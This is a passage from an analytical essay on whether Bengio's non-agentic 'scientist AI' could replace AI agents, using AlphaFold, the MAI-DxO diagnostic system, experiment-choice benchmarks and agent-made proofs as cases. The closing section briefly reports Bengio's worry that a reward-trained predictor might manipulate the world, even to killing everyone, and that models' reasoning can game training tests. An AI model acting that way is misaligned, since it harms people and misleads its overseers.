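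Companies' decisions about what to give away fit this pattern. Google DeepMind offers single-protein structures for free, while its drug-discovery spin-off, Isomorphic Labs, has kept private a model that made large gains in predictions for interacting proteins. Where predictions still have room to improve, a better model has commercial value, and a developer with a modest budget could fall behind.

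Success in drug development is even further away. A molecule can fit its target perfectly and still fail because it is toxic, because the body breaks it down too quickly, or because the target does not cause the disease.

### What AlphaFold displaced

Laboratories still spend $100,000 on an experimental structure, even though a free prediction is available for almost any protein. Hill and Stein counted 61,638 structures that laboratories deposited in the Protein Data Bank, the public archive, between 2017 and early 2024. The rate of deposits did not fall after July 2021, when the first large set of predictions appeared. Structural biologists may simply like doing what they are trained to do, but leading journals also kept publishing the results at about the same rate. Experiments can also show what a standard prediction does not, such as the shape a protein takes with a particular drug attached.

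Laboratories mostly use the predictions inside their experiments. In X-ray crystallography, the most common method, researchers fire X-rays at a crystal of the protein and work out which structure would scatter them in the observed pattern. This is much easier if they can start from a similar structure, which used to have to come from an earlier experiment. Proteins with a close solved relative were then about 40 percentage points more likely than others to be solved this way. By early 2024, the gap was under ten points, and researchers had used an AlphaFold prediction for more than half of the structures that had a reported starting model but no such relative.

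Hill and Stein also looked at other research, using 546,646 proteins. AlphaFold gave biologists a lot of new information about proteins with no experimental structure, and much less about those that already had one. Research on the first group grew faster after 2021, by 16–25% relative to the second group and by 35–40% in 2024 alone, which suggests that the predictions mattered. In early drug research, the number of published tests of whether small molecules bind to these proteins did not rise detectably, although the estimate is imprecise and companies keep many of their tests secret.

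Mohnen and Gans (2026), in *How AI Impacts the Quest for Knowledge*, instead compared proteins with one another. For each of 530,495 proteins, they measured the share of the chain that AlphaFold predicts with high confidence, and tested whether experiments increased more where that share was larger. For a fully covered protein, deposits rose by 41%, and follow-up deposits on proteins that already had a structure rose by 64%. First structures of unsolved proteins did not increase. These increases are compatible with a flat total, because extra work on some proteins can come at the expense of others. However, Hill and Stein cite work by Qian, who found structural biologists moving away from very well-predicted proteins.

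In a third study, *AI in Science*, Ampudia Vicente and Richardson (2025) found a similar increase for individual researchers. They analysed 5 million publications, patents and protein structures, and compared researchers who built on AlphaFold 2 with others in structural biology. The AlphaFold group submitted experimental structures at a 45–49% higher rate, but published only 2.5% more papers. These are associations, and energetic laboratories may simply have adopted the program sooner. Google DeepMind supported the study, but the Innovation Growth Lab carried it out and kept control of the methods and the report.

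AlphaFold therefore displaced little experimental work, and it displaced no agents, because laboratories were not using AI agents to solve protein structures in 2021. It replaced older prediction software and some of the harder ways of interpreting X-ray data. It may also have prevented some later demand for agents. But the experiments could still be automated, and by two of the three studies' estimates, AlphaFold has made more of them worth doing.

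### Agents as customers

Agents can also use a predictor as a tool. In *The Virtual Lab of AI agents designs new SARS-CoV-2 nanobodies* (Swanson, Wu and colleagues, 2025), a team of language-model agents designed nanobodies (small antibody fragments) against recent variants of the Covid virus. The agents built their procedure from existing programs. One program proposed mutations, a version of AlphaFold predicted how each mutated nanobody would attach to the virus's spike protein, and another program estimated how strongly it would bind. Human researchers made and tested 92 of the designs, and two showed improved binding to recent variants.

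Finding the structures of 92 designs by experiment, at $100,000 each, would have cost $9.2 million. With a free predictor, the agents could check the designs for little more than the cost of computing. The predictor complements the agents because it makes them more useful and they increase its use.

*Dream-Folding-Bench* (Zheng, 2026) tested whether coding agents can predict protein structures without a specialised model. The best agents did reasonably well with access to databases of sequences and structures, and much worse without it. They were also barely better than chance at choosing the best of their own attempts. AlphaFold 2 is very good at choosing among candidates. When the CASP organisers supplied about 8,000 candidate structures per target in 2024, the one that its confidence scores ranked highest was typically within 0.02 of the best, on an accuracy scale from 0 to 1.

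Agents may well catch up with AlphaFold, but for single proteins they would gain little by it. AlphaFold's predictions for these proteins leave little room for improvement by any predictor, so an agent that could predict a protein's shape perfectly would have hardly any advantage over one that looked up AlphaFold's prediction.

### Sufficient for one task

Bengio and colleagues were right that specialised networks "might be sufficient (for now)" for predicting the shapes of single proteins, and the networks have been sufficient for six years. But predicting these shapes is only one task in a much larger domain. Structural biologists also want to know how proteins move, what binds to them and how strongly, and a program that predicts shapes well enough can be nearly useless for these other questions. Bengio and colleagues add in the same sentence that narrow networks "could assist human researchers",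 and the laboratory evidence supports this weaker claim much better.

Protein folding was also an unusually favourable task because it had a precise definition, a blind test and about 130,000 different protein structures, which laboratories had spent five decades determining. Far less data is available for RNA. The Protein Data Bank released only 116 RNA-only structures in 2024, and Kryshtafovych and colleagues think this shortage is the most likely reason that RNA predictions are poor. For proteins with small molecules attached, the OpenBind project aims to produce 500,000 experimental structures in five years. If it succeeds, a cheap specialised model may be enough for them too, but only because someone funded the experiments that produced the data.

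This case better supports displacement by rule. If a law restricted agents, biologists would keep the benefits of the database and the prediction servers and lose only what agents add to them. Building these tools did not require anything close to parity with frontier AI systems.

### Making narrow models from a general one

For problems that need a more creative, general approach, Bengio and colleagues suggest distillation, which means training a small model on the outputs of a more capable one. A general Scientist AI would be used to train narrow models, each covering one area of science. Each narrow model would gain some of the general model's ability to handle new cases, and its limited scope should make it safer to release.

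Where a field already has good data, a specialised model can be trained by distillation without a general model as the teacher. AlphaFold 2 is an example. Jumper and colleagues first trained a network on experimental structures and used it to predict the shapes of about 350,000 further sequences. They then trained the same design from scratch on the experimental data and the confident predictions, which improved accuracy considerably.

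A general model would be most valuable as a teacher where data are scarce. It might, for example, combine physics, chemistry and the published literature to work out how strongly a molecule binds, producing training examples that no laboratory has measured. It could also simulate cases for the student to learn from, as the world model does for the inference machine in Bengio's design. But specialists can run simulations too, and Kryshtafovych and colleagues mention simulated binding data as a possible source of training examples, so the general model would have to produce better examples than specialists can.

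Distillation makes the student model cheap to run, but someone must first pay to train the teacher, and the student's capability depends on the teacher's. This removes most of the appeal of narrow models for a builder with a modest budget. The expense might be worthwhile if one teacher served dozens of sciences, since each would bear only a small share. But the teacher would then need to outperform specialised programs in the fields where those programs are still weak, which is a much higher standard than AlphaFold had to meet.

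## Medical diagnosis, where the product is advice

A doctor with a puzzling patient wants to know what is wrong and what to find out next. Someone has to draw the blood and give the drugs whichever system supplies the answer, so an agent has much less of a labour advantage than in freelance work, and whether a buyer would choose a non-agentic system depends mainly on accuracy. But diagnosis, unlike predicting the shape of a protein, takes many steps, and people build agents for tasks like choosing the next step.

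The most detailed evidence comes from MAI-DxO, the Microsoft AI Diagnostic Orchestrator. Microsoft's researchers described it in a 2025 preprint and published the full study in *Science* in October 2026.

### Turning a case into questions and priced tests

*Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025) builds its test from 304 cases in the *New England Journal of Medicine*, which selects them for difficulty and teaching value. The journal gives readers the full case, but the doctor or AI system being tested starts with only two or three sentences, for example that a 29-year-old woman has a sore throat with swelling and bleeding, and that antibiotics have not helped. The doctor or system can then ask questions, order tests, or commit to a final diagnosis, which ends the case.

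A language model called the gatekeeper has the full case file and reveals only what the player requests. It refuses vague requests such as "blood work". If the player requests a test that isn't in the file, the gatekeeper generates a plausible result, because "not available" would hint that the player was on the wrong track. Doctors reviewed 508 of its replies and concluded that none gave away the diagnosis.

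Each test has a price, mostly from a large American health system's 2023 price list, and each round of questions is charged as a $300 doctor's visit. Another model grades the final diagnosis from 1 to 5. A grade of 4 or 5 counts as correct, meaning that the diagnosis would lead to largely the same treatment as the published one.

MAI-DxO gives a single language model five roles:

- one keeps a list of the three likeliest diseases and updates their probabilities after each finding;
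- one picks up to three tests that would best distinguish between them;
- one argues against the leading diagnosis;
- one looks for cheaper ways to get the same information;
- one checks the others' work for consistency.

The panel then asks a question, orders a test or, if it is certain enough, commits to a diagnosis. In one case, a patient in hospital for alcohol withdrawal had drunk hand sanitiser. OpenAI's o3 model, working without the panel, treated an antibiotic as the likely cause, ordered a brain scan and other expensive tests, and reached the wrong diagnosis at a cost of $3,431. The panel asked about hand sanitiser before ordering any tests and reached the right diagnosis for $795.

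### The doctors in the comparison

Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026) reports that MAI-DxO correctly diagnosed 83% of the very hard cases, against 36% for the doctors. On more typical emergency cases, it scored 80% against 47%. The doctors were primary care physicians and general internists who worked alone and could consult reference materials. In the preprint, 21 such doctors, with a median of 12 years' experience, worked without search engines or any other outside help. They averaged 20%, and the best reached 41%. Reference materials probably account for much of the rise from 20% to 36%, though the two groups of doctors may also have differed.

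Even 36% understates what a hospital can do, because specialists or teams usually handle such cases and, as Begeek's *DxO* (2026) points out, none took part. The journal's cases also include no healthy patients, so Nori and colleagues could not measure how often MAI-DxO finds a disease in someone who has none. The emergency cases are closer to ordinary work, but the size of the AI's lead on them seems to vary by study. Semafor's *AI outperforms doctors in ER diagnoses* (2026) describes a separate experiment in which an OpenAI model got 67% right or nearly right and doctors got 55%.

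In the preprint, the doctors spent an average of $2,963 per case on visits and tests. With o3 as its model, MAI-DxO reached 79.9% accuracy at $2,396 per case in a version that tracked its budget, and 85.5% at $7,184 in a version that ran several panels in parallel. Computation cost about $0.15 per case.

### How far MAI-DxO is an agent

MAI-DxO fits the definition of an agent. Its goal is to find the right diagnosis at a reasonable cost, and it plans each step based on the last. But it can only ask questions and order tests, and a clinician could carry out or refuse each of these steps. It has two of Bengio's three pillars, intelligence and a goal, but very few affordances, which are the third.

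A scientist AI would not need the goal either. The doctor would ask it how probable each candidate disease is, given the findings so far, and how probable each test result would be if the patient had that disease. An ordinary program could use these probabilities to rank the tests by expected information (how much the result is likely to narrow down the diagnosis), taking their prices into account. The doctor would choose a test and include its result in the next query.

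凤凰网's *顶刊给“AI医生”正名* (2026) retells an example from the study in which a patient had been falling for months, had weak legs, bruised easily and was losing teeth. GPT-5 alone focused on nerve disorders and settled on a vague explanation with several causes. MAI-DxO connected the bleeding gums with an earlier stomach bypass and a diet low in fruit, and a vitamin C test confirmed scurvy. A scientist AI could rank that test first, because a very low result is much more likely with scurvy than with a nerve disorder. The hard part is thinking of scurvy, which the component that proposes explanations would have to do in Bengio's design.

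Researchers have built diagnostic programs on these principles since the 1960s, and some matched experts in fields such as kidney disease. Nori and colleagues explain that few hospitals adopted the programs, largely because experts had to supply the probabilities linking findings to diseases. A scientist AI could estimate those probabilities itself.

Choosing tests one at a time therefore doesn't require an agent, as long as a doctor makes a real decision between the steps. If hospital staff automatically carried out the top test on the list, the combination would behave much like MAI-DxO. Some developers want to automate more of the process. *DxDirector* presents a small model that starts from a patient's vague complaint and directs the whole diagnosis, because existing models leave doctors with a heavy workload. A better adviser would not satisfy a hospital that buys such a model to save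 labour.

### What a weaker model costs in accuracy

Microsoft tried MAI-DxO with models from several companies, so the results show how much accuracy a buyer loses by using an older or cheaper model. The table gives scores on the hard cases. The figures for GPT-4o and o3 come from Nori and colleagues, and the others come from Begeek.

| Model | Released | Alone | With MAI-DxO |
|---|---|---|---|
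| GPT-4o | May 2024 | 49.3% | – |
| o3 | April 2025 | 78.6% | 81.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | June 2025 | 46.4% | Almost 69% |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 78.9% | About 83% |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | About 72% | Almost 87% |

On these cases, a year's lag reduced accuracy much less in 2026 than in 2025. In April 2025, a hospital that used GPT-4o instead of the new o3 was 11 months behind and lost 29 points of accuracy, or 2.7 for each month of lag. A year later, a hospital that kept o3 and the panel instead of moving to GPT-5.5 and the panel lost only about 5 points, or 0.4 a month. This comparison is rough because the preprint and the final study may have differed in other ways. The first gap also includes the arrival of models that reason at length before they answer, a jump that may not happen again.

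Without the panel, GPT-5.5 scored lower than GPT-5 and o3, so newer models evidently don't always diagnose better when given only a short prompt.

Gemini 2.5 Flash is a better guide to what a small budget can buy, since it was cheap even when it was new. Alone, it trailed GPT-5 by 32.5 points, and the panel reduced the gap to about 14. A developer with little money could build such a panel, because it is only a way of prompting the model. But Сизов (2026) observes in *Microsoft каже, що їхній штучний інтелект перевершує діагностику лікарів у складних випадках* that the difference between strong and weak models was still larger than the improvement from the panel. The panel hardly helped GPT-5 or GPT-5.5 on emergency cases, where GPT-5.5 scored about 85% with or without it.

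There is also some encouraging evidence for open-weight models. *Evaluating DeepSeek in Real-World Clinical Scenarios on Performance and Safeguards* found that one of them, DeepSeek-R1, tied with an OpenAI reasoning model at 30 correct diagnoses out of 47. But with so few cases, each score has a margin of error of about 14 percentage points either way, so one model could still be substantially better than the other.

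### From beating the doctor to beating the best AI

A cheap adviser would be good enough if the alternative were an unaided generalist. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash, each working alone, diagnosed more of the hard cases correctly than the doctors did. In 1,000 such cases, Gemini with the panel would correctly diagnose about 330 more than doctors with reference materials.

That comparison matters to the first hospital that considers buying an adviser. Once several advisers are available, outperforming the doctors will no longer be enough to make a sale, because hospitals will compare the advisers with each other. Gemini with the panel would get about 180 *fewer* cases right than GPT-5.5 with the panel.

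A low price won't help a less accurate model much either. Suppose the best adviser charges $10 a case, a rival is free, and the best one is right 5 percentage points more often. The hospital then pays $200 for each additional correct diagnosis ($10 / 0.05), less than the benchmark's price for a single visit to the doctor. A model that avoids one unnecessary scan could also save many times its fee. This weakens the cheap-entry argument, because the modest builder's savings on computing are trivial next to the cost of tests and mistakes.

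The weaker adviser is most likely to stay competitive if the differences become too small to matter, as they did for single proteins. According to Сизов, Microsoft's researchers told TechCrunch that gains naturally shrink as models approach the theoretical maximum. The difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5 with the panel is about 4 points, which could be chance in a test of 304 cases. But on hard cases, 87% accuracy still leaves about one patient in eight with the wrong diagnosis, and a hospital would pay for a system that diagnosed some of those patients correctly.

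### What could hold the standard still

Regulatory approval is closer to a pass mark than to a comparison with the latest model. A regulator asks whether a product is safe and effective for its stated use, and doesn't withdraw approval because a competitor has released a better model. Approval also slows down the leaders if they have to test each new version. Evidence takes time even without a regulator. Microsoft's preprint came out 16 months before the paper in *Science*, and GPT-5.5 was six months old by the time the paper appeared. A hospital that insists on clinical evidence will usually be buying a model that is about a year old, which gives a developer a year behind the frontier a better chance. However, a small nonprofit would have to pay as much for trials as Microsoft does.

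American law also favours advice that a doctor can check. The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 exempts some software from regulation as a medical device if, among other conditions, it supports health professionals and lets them independently review the basis for its recommendations. A scientist AI that set out its reasons might qualify, while a system that ordered tests on its own authority would be much less likely to.

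Hospitals may not want to change models constantly. Nori and colleagues say one advantage of MAI-DxO is that it works with many models, so a health system need not "version chase" every release.

Liability is a less dependable protection for weaker advisers. Doctors are responsible for the diagnoses they sign, so they may well prefer an adviser that gives clear reasons to one that is slightly more accurate. But in malpractice cases, courts generally judge doctors by what a competent doctor would have done. Once most hospitals have a system that catches scurvy, a doctor whose cheaper system missed it will have to justify the miss. Liability may therefore keep the standard advisers must meet steady for a few years and then raise it.

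Calibrated probabilities could help a hospital more than a few extra points of accuracy. As an illustration, suppose a hospital has 100 cases and can send 30 to specialists, who get 90% of them right. Adviser A is right in 87 cases but sounds equally confident in all of them, so the hospital can only choose the 30 at random. It should expect about 12 errors, 9 among the 70 cases it keeps and 3 among those it sends. Adviser B is right in only 82 cases, but 15 of its 18 errors are among the 30 cases where it reports the most doubt. The hospital sends those 30 and should expect 6 errors, 3 among the cases it keeps and 3 among those it sends. Even if the specialists got only 75% of these harder cases right, the total would be between 10 and 11, still fewer than with A.

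Better calibration is the best argument for accepting a scientist AI that is somewhat behind the frontier, but it works only if the frontier models are badly calibrated. MAI-DxO already keeps probabilities for its leading diagnoses. Nori and colleagues graded only its final diagnosis and spending, so their results don't show how far a doctor could trust those probabilities.

### When patients and doctors use the advice

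People often fail to benefit from good advice. *Insights from CODEX Director Sumant Ranji, MD, SFHM* discusses a randomised trial by Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), which gave members of the public written medical scenarios and asked what might be wrong and where to seek care. The language models alone identified a relevant condition about 95% of the time. People using the same models did so less than 35% of the time, no better than a control group without them. Ranji concludes that human clinicians still have an advantage in real-world triage, where information is incomplete and disorganised.

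Doctors can also fail to get the full benefit of a model's advice. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (2024), a randomised trial with 50 doctors, Goh and colleagues found that those with access to GPT-4 scored 76% and those with only their usual resources scored 74%. GPT-4 alone scored 16 points higher than the doctors without it, so the doctors with access gained about an eighth of the possible improvement.

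A 2026 study in *JAMA Network Open*, as described by M3 Global Research, concluded that the models were not ready to make clinical decisions autonomously and found that they tend to settle on a diagnosis too early when several are possible. MAI-DxO has a role devoted to this problem, but so far it has worked only on simulated patients. Microsoft plans a study with Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston in which patients will get their normal care and those who consent will also talk to MAI-DxO. The researchers will compare its recommendations with the doctors'. That should show whether the advice is good, but not whether doctors would follow it.

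If doctors ignore most of an AI adviser's recommendations, matching the capability of frontier systems matters less than it seems. An adviser from last year whose explanations change doctors' minds could help more patients than a better one whose explanations don't. But evidence that doctors ignore advice also gives hospitals a reason to remove them from the process, as happened with human players in human-computer chess teams.

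For now, the law generally reserves prescribing and many other medical decisions for licensed people, so medicine already has a mild form of displacement by rule. When Microsoft announced MAI-DxO, it presented the system as a complement to doctors (Mikhail, 2025, *Microsoft claims its AI tool can diagnose complex medical cases*). As long as a doctor has to make the decision, a scientist AI could replace MAI-DxO if it were about as accurate, or somewhat less accurate but better calibrated. Hospitals would still have reason to buy agents for booking, billing and keeping records.

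## Choosing experiments and proving theorems

Diagnosis resembles scientific research on a small scale, since in both, people have several explanations for what they see and look for the test that would best distinguish them. But a doctor usually picks from a list of known tests, while a scientist may have to invent one and wait months for the result. Bengio and colleagues argue that a system which only makes predictions can help scientists find these tests too, "obviating the need for reinforcement learning agents in scientific discovery". If they are right, a laboratory could buy a scientist AI instead of an agent.

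### The research cycle

The cycle they propose goes as follows:

1. The scientist AI takes in the data collected so far.
2. It gives each theory that could explain the data a probability.
3. It predicts the result of each possible experiment under each theory, and a simple calculation shows how much the experiment would be likely to teach.
4. People choose an experiment and run it.
5. The result joins the data, and the cycle starts again.

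The calculation in step 3 uses entropy, a measure of uncertainty. If the theories have probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on, the entropy is

H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

and its unit is the bit. Two equally likely theories have an entropy of 1 bit, which falls to 0 once one of them is certain. The information gain of an experiment is the expected fall in entropy:

information gain = H(theories) − expected H(theories | result)

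Suppose theories A and B are equally likely. One experiment comes out positive with probability 0.9 if A is true and 0.1 if B is true. A positive result raises the probability of A to 0.9, and a negative result lowers it to 0.1. Either way, 0.47 bits of uncertainty remain, so the information gain is 0.53 bits. A second experiment comes out positive with probability 0.6 if A is true and 0.4 if B is true. It leaves 0.97 bits of uncertainty, so the information gain is only 0.03 bits. A single run of the first experiment makes one theory nine times as likely as the other. A laboratory that could run only the second would have to repeat it about 25 times, on average, to reach at least that ratio.

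The arithmetic is simple, and the skill is in knowing that the first experiment's probabilities are 0.9 and 0.1. Suppose a weaker world model estimates them at 0.6 and 0.4, and estimates the second experiment's at 0.7 and 0.3. It then calculates that the first experiment is worth 0.03 bits and the second 0.12, so it recommends the second. The laboratory gets 0.03 bits instead of 0.53, and it cannot easily notice the mistake, because a single result, positive or negative, is compatible with either set of probabilities.

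A theory missing from the list does more damage. If theories A and B predict the same result for an experiment, that experiment has zero information gain and ranks last. A third theory that nobody has thought of might predict a quite different result, but the laboratory would never find out because it wouldn't run the experiment.

Looking only one experiment ahead is another weakness. Calibrating an instrument gives no information about A or B, but it may make the next ten experiments worth running. A program can look further ahead if each prediction takes little compute. With ten options at each step and two possible results for each, looking three steps ahead means evaluating 10 × 2 × 10 × 2 × 10 = 4,000 final experiments instead of 10.

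A program that plans several experiments ahead and carries out the plan is an agent, and Bengio seems to accept this. He told 80,000 Hours that a good probabilistic predictor can estimate information gain, but that a system built on it to pick which experiment to run enters "the realm of agentic systems". He would add a guardrail to reject experiments that might hurt people. The 2025 paper, however, presents experimental design as a task that doesn't need an agent. The two positions are compatible if the system only ranks the options and a scientist makes a real choice between them, as a doctor can with diagnostic tests.

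### Separating judgement from execution

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measured how well AI systems choose experiments in AI research. It divided the work between two systems. The Researcher, the model under test, describes each experiment and interprets the result. The Coder, always Claude Opus 4.8, writes the code, runs it and reports the numbers without offering advice. The Researcher never sees the code, so its score should depend on its judgement rather than its programming.

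Jaffe and Sherburn keep the details of the eight tasks secret so that the answers can't end up in training data, but the tasks include choosing training text, training and fine-tuning language models, modelling human preferences and making models resist adversarial prompts. They did publish one task they had decided not to use. In it, the Researcher selects 500 million tokens (words or parts of words) from about 5 billion tokens of raw web text in nine languages. A small model is trained on the selection, and the aim is for it to predict good text in all nine languages. The languages count equally, but the German pool has 1.2 billion tokens and the Zulu pool 12 million.

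Each attempt can use 40 hours on a single H100, a chip for training AI models. Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 human experts, who had recently worked at places such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford. At least two of them attempted each task, with the same Coder and the same limits, and the best attempt became the standard.

The main measure divides the computing time the expert needed to reach a given score by the computing time the model needed. Claude Opus 5.5 came first of the 20 models at 2.3, so it needed less than half the expert's computing time. The 95% confidence interval is wide, from 1.15 to 4.37, because results varied a lot between tasks. An attempt by Opus 5.5 cost $282 on average, compared with $9,123 for an expert. The efficiency of the best models has doubled about every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before that.

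Jaffe and Sherburn also let Opus 4.8 do the whole job itself, and it was no more efficient than when it could only send instructions to the Coder (0.80 compared with 0.84). This is encouraging for anyone who wants to sell an AI that only gives advice, although splitting the work roughly doubled the cost of an attempt, from $101 to $190.

However, the Researcher is still an agent. It works towards a high score through 20 or more experiments, keeps notes and cancels runs that look hopeless. A scientist AI in its place would need a person to do those things. The Coder is an agent too, and a laboratory that bought a scientist AI would presumably keep it, since few people would want to go back to writing all the code themselves. In AI research, a scientist AI could therefore replace at most the Researcher, and its advice, if good, might give the Coder more to do.

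Jaffe and Sherburn also tested models on predicting experimental results, the skill at the centre of Bengio's cycle. They gave models the descriptions of 1,173 experiments, along with the earlier results from the same attempts, and asked them to predict each score. Models have closed about half the gap between naively guessing that the score will be the same as last time and making the best prediction that random variation allows. At the current rate, they will have closed 90% of it by late 2030.

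Prediction has therefore improved slowly, while efficiency in choosing experiments has shot up. This suggests that choosing experiments takes more than predicting their results, which is a problem for a design that only predicts. But it also leaves a lot of room for a better predictor. When Jaffe and Sherburn made Claude Opus 5.0 think for longer between experiments, it often wrote down numerical predictions before seeing the results, and its efficiency rose by 38%. (The confidence interval includes no improvement at all.)

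### What a lag costs

If efficiency keeps doubling every three months, a system m months behind the frontier needs 2^(m/3) times as much computing to get the same result. A three-month lag doubles the requirement, and a nine-month lag multiplies it by eight, so 40 hours of experiments become 320. This is an extrapolation from a short trend. The confidence interval for the doubling time is 1.7 to 5.0 months, so a nine-month lag could multiply the requirement by anywhere from 3.5 to 39.

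More chips would not fully make up for the lag. Each experiment in *TasteVal* builds on the last, so even a laboratory with eight times as many chips could not run the extra hours of experiments all at once.

Trailing the leading model has a much smaller effect on final scores. They have doubled only every 14.6 months, and at that rate a nine-month lag lowers the final score by about a third. The two trends are compatible because the last part of the score takes a lot of computation to gain. The table compares the leading model with two open-weight models, which a builder with a modest budget would start from.

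| Researcher | Efficiency | Final score |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 2.30 | 1.14 |
| Best human expert on each task | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| GLM 5.3 (open-weight) | 0.59 | 0.89 |
| Kimi K3 (open-weight) | 0.45 | 0.89 |

GLM 5.3 needs almost four times as much computing as Opus 5.5, a lag of about six months on the recent trend. But if both use their full 40 hours, GLM 5.3 gets 78% of Opus 5.5's score, which might satisfy a university group.

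How much the group should pay for a better adviser depends on how much its experiments cost. Jaffe and Sherburn price an hour on the chip at $2.50, so using four times as much computing costs an extra $300. A company whose experiments would cost $1 million with the best adviser would spend almost $3 million more with the weaker one, and it would also finish later. Task sufficiency is therefore a realistic standard when experiments are cheap, but when they are expensive, even a free adviser has to be close to the frontier.

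The cheap-entry argument is weaker where experiments are expensive, as they are in much of the science that people most want to speed up. *Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery* (Zitnik et al., 2026) describes laboratory tests in biomedicine as slow, costly and only partly informative. Nobody has measured whether a lag matters as much in biology as it does in *TasteVal*, where results come back quickly and a clear score shows whether an idea worked. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the score on four tasks, efficiency roughly halved for both a stronger and a weaker model, so the stronger one kept its advantage.

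The experiments in *TasteVal* were also not very original. Jaffe and Sherburn had a model classify 540 of the submissions, and it found none with a truly new component. The human experts produced none either. Most progress so far has come from tuning and combining known methods, and it could slow when those run out.

*TasteVal* also leaves out the choice of which problem to work on. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested a version of that choice by asking models which of two AI safety research proposals was better. This is a single question with a single answer, so it would suit a scientist AI well. Claude Fable 5 agreed with experienced researchers on 60% of the 92 pairs, while the researchers agreed with each other on an estimated 77%. Guessing would give 50%, and with so few pairs the margin of error is about 10 points, so Fable 5 may have done little better than guessing. A scientist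 AI could therefore outperform current models on this task without being very good at it.

### Teams of agents that prove theorems

Mathematics doesn't need a laboratory, and checking an answer can take almost no effort. A mathematician or an AI system can write a proof in a formal language such as Lean, and a program then verifies every step, so it is practical to generate huge numbers of attempts and keep the few that work. In late 2026, teams of agents did this very successfully.

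In December, Google DeepMind published a proof of one case of the Cohen–Lenstra conjecture, a set of predictions from 1984. Every whole number has a unique factorisation into primes, but this can fail in larger number systems, such as those that include the square root of a negative number. Each such system has a class group, which measures how badly unique factorisation fails. For any odd prime ℓ, some elements of the group give the identity (the element that leaves others unchanged) when ℓ copies are combined. Cohen and Lenstra predicted that the number of these elements averages exactly 2 across the systems built from square roots of negative numbers.

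Mathematicians proved the ℓ = 3 case of the Cohen-Lenstra conjecture in 1971, but for ℓ = 5 they could not even show that the average was finite. Radar Digital's *DeepMind claims proof of the Cohen-Lenstra conjecture* (2026) reports a new proof that it is exactly 2. Cogentic, a team of agents running on an internal version of Gemini 4, produced the proof with guidance from the mathematician Carlo Pagano.

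According to 新智元's *谷歌隐藏版Gemini 4 攻破菲奖级数论难题！261页论文通过Lean验证* (2026), Cogentic first improved a bound that had stood for 26 years, then proved that the average was finite, and reached the exact value only after Pagano's team pushed it to continue. The central trick starts with an element x that satisfies 5x = 0. Setting y = 2x gives 2y = 4x = −x. The linked relations y = 2x and 2y = −x replace one condition of degree five with a problem of degree three, the same degree as in the case from 1971. Counting the solutions was harder. In the 1971 case, the solutions lie on a regular lattice, so mathematicians can count them by measuring a volume. The new problem involves a highly nonlinear seven-dimensional space, where the errors in such a count can hide the answer. Cogentic used ergodic theory, which studies the average behaviour of systems over time, to prove that the remaining errors cancel out.

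According to 新智元, the team's scheduler divides the problem into several lines of attack, and separate provers pursue them in parallel. The scheduler may not guess the answer or favour a line of attack. One group of reviewers then looks for errors in each draft, while another compares the drafts to find blind spots they share. The reviewers treat every step as wrong until they have a strict proof of it. When a draft fails, the team keeps a permanent record of any intermediate results (lemmas) that hold up, and it records the dead ends too.

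Other teams have done comparable work. *A Swarm of 10,000 AI Agents Solved Navier-Stokes* (Linford, 2026) reports that about 10,000 agents at OpenAI resolved a famous problem about the equations of fluid flow in September. *谷歌研究院发布6篇由AI完成的数学论文，包含数论、博弈论、图论* (杨, 2026) describes six papers that Cogentic produced in November from only the problem statements, with no mathematician involved. One of them improved a theoretical limit on factoring large numbers that had not improved since 1992. On a smaller scale, *MechMath Agent Team* (2026) describes a system of three specialised agents that solved ten open problems in two months.

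### Could single queries have done it?

If a scientist AI had given a 0.99 probability that the conjecture was true, it would have been right, but number theorists would have learned very little because they wanted a proof. The AI would also have to supply the reasoning, which would be the Explainer's job in Bengio's design.

The harder problem is length. Suppose a proof needs ten lemmas, that a system has a 20% chance of proving any one of them at each attempt, and that a program checks the results. If the system has to get all ten right in a single answer, it will need 1/0.2¹⁰, or nearly 10 million, attempts on average. If it can save each lemma once it is proved and move on to the next, it will need 10/0.2 = 50. (This assumes that somebody has already worked out which ten lemmas to prove, which may be the hardest part.)

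A long proof therefore needs the ledger, and other proving systems have one too. *Turing Agent* (2026) surveys several, including Danus, in which parallel workers share a graph of reviewed facts. Bengio's design deliberately keeps no memory between queries, so the ledger would have to be stored outside it.

A mathematician could read each answer and write the next query by hand. At five minutes per query, 10,000 queries would take about five months of full-time work, a reasonable amount of time to spend on a conjecture that had been open for 42 years. A million queries would take 40 years. A team of 10,000 agents could make a million queries with only 100 each.

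A program could also keep the ledger and send the next query automatically. This would be fast, but the program and predictor together would be an agent. That agent would be fairly harmless if it could only write mathematics and run a proof checker, and it would be easy to build for anyone who already had the predictor. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (Liu, 2026) defines an agent as a model plus a "harness", which manages the model's input.

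So a scientist AI answering single queries could probably not have proved this case of the conjecture in any reasonable time, but it could have been a useful part of the system that did. Most of the work did not require the best model available. If a weaker model has a 10% chance of proving each lemma instead of 20%, the expected number of attempts rises only from 50 to 100, and each attempt takes little compute. A stronger model is needed only for steps that the weaker one would never find. Replacing one condition of degree five with two linked relations may have been such a step, since number theorists had missed it for decades.

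There is also work for a scientist AI after the proof. Pagano understood the main idea only once Cogentic had finished. He then turned it into a general method for every odd prime and gave that method to the agents, which used it to prove further results. A system that is good at explaining could help with this kind of work, but the demand for that help comes from the agents' proofs, so the system would complement the agents rather than replace them.

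### Reasoning without reinforcement learning

All of this assumes that a scientist AI could reason about as well as the leading models. Developers train those models partly by reinforcement learning, which Bengio's design rules out. He worries that even a system rewarded for accurate predictions could earn more reward by making the world easier to predict. In the extreme case, he told 80,000 Hours, it could do this by killing everyone.

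He doesn't think giving up reinforcement learning would make the system less capable. His training method is closer to the first stage of training today's language models, when they learn to predict text, and he says this stage works better than reinforcement learning. He also distrusts the reasoning that current models write out before they answer, because it can include steps that sound good and pass the tests used in training without supporting the conclusion. The Explainer would have to produce arguments that break down into separate steps, as a mathematical proof does.

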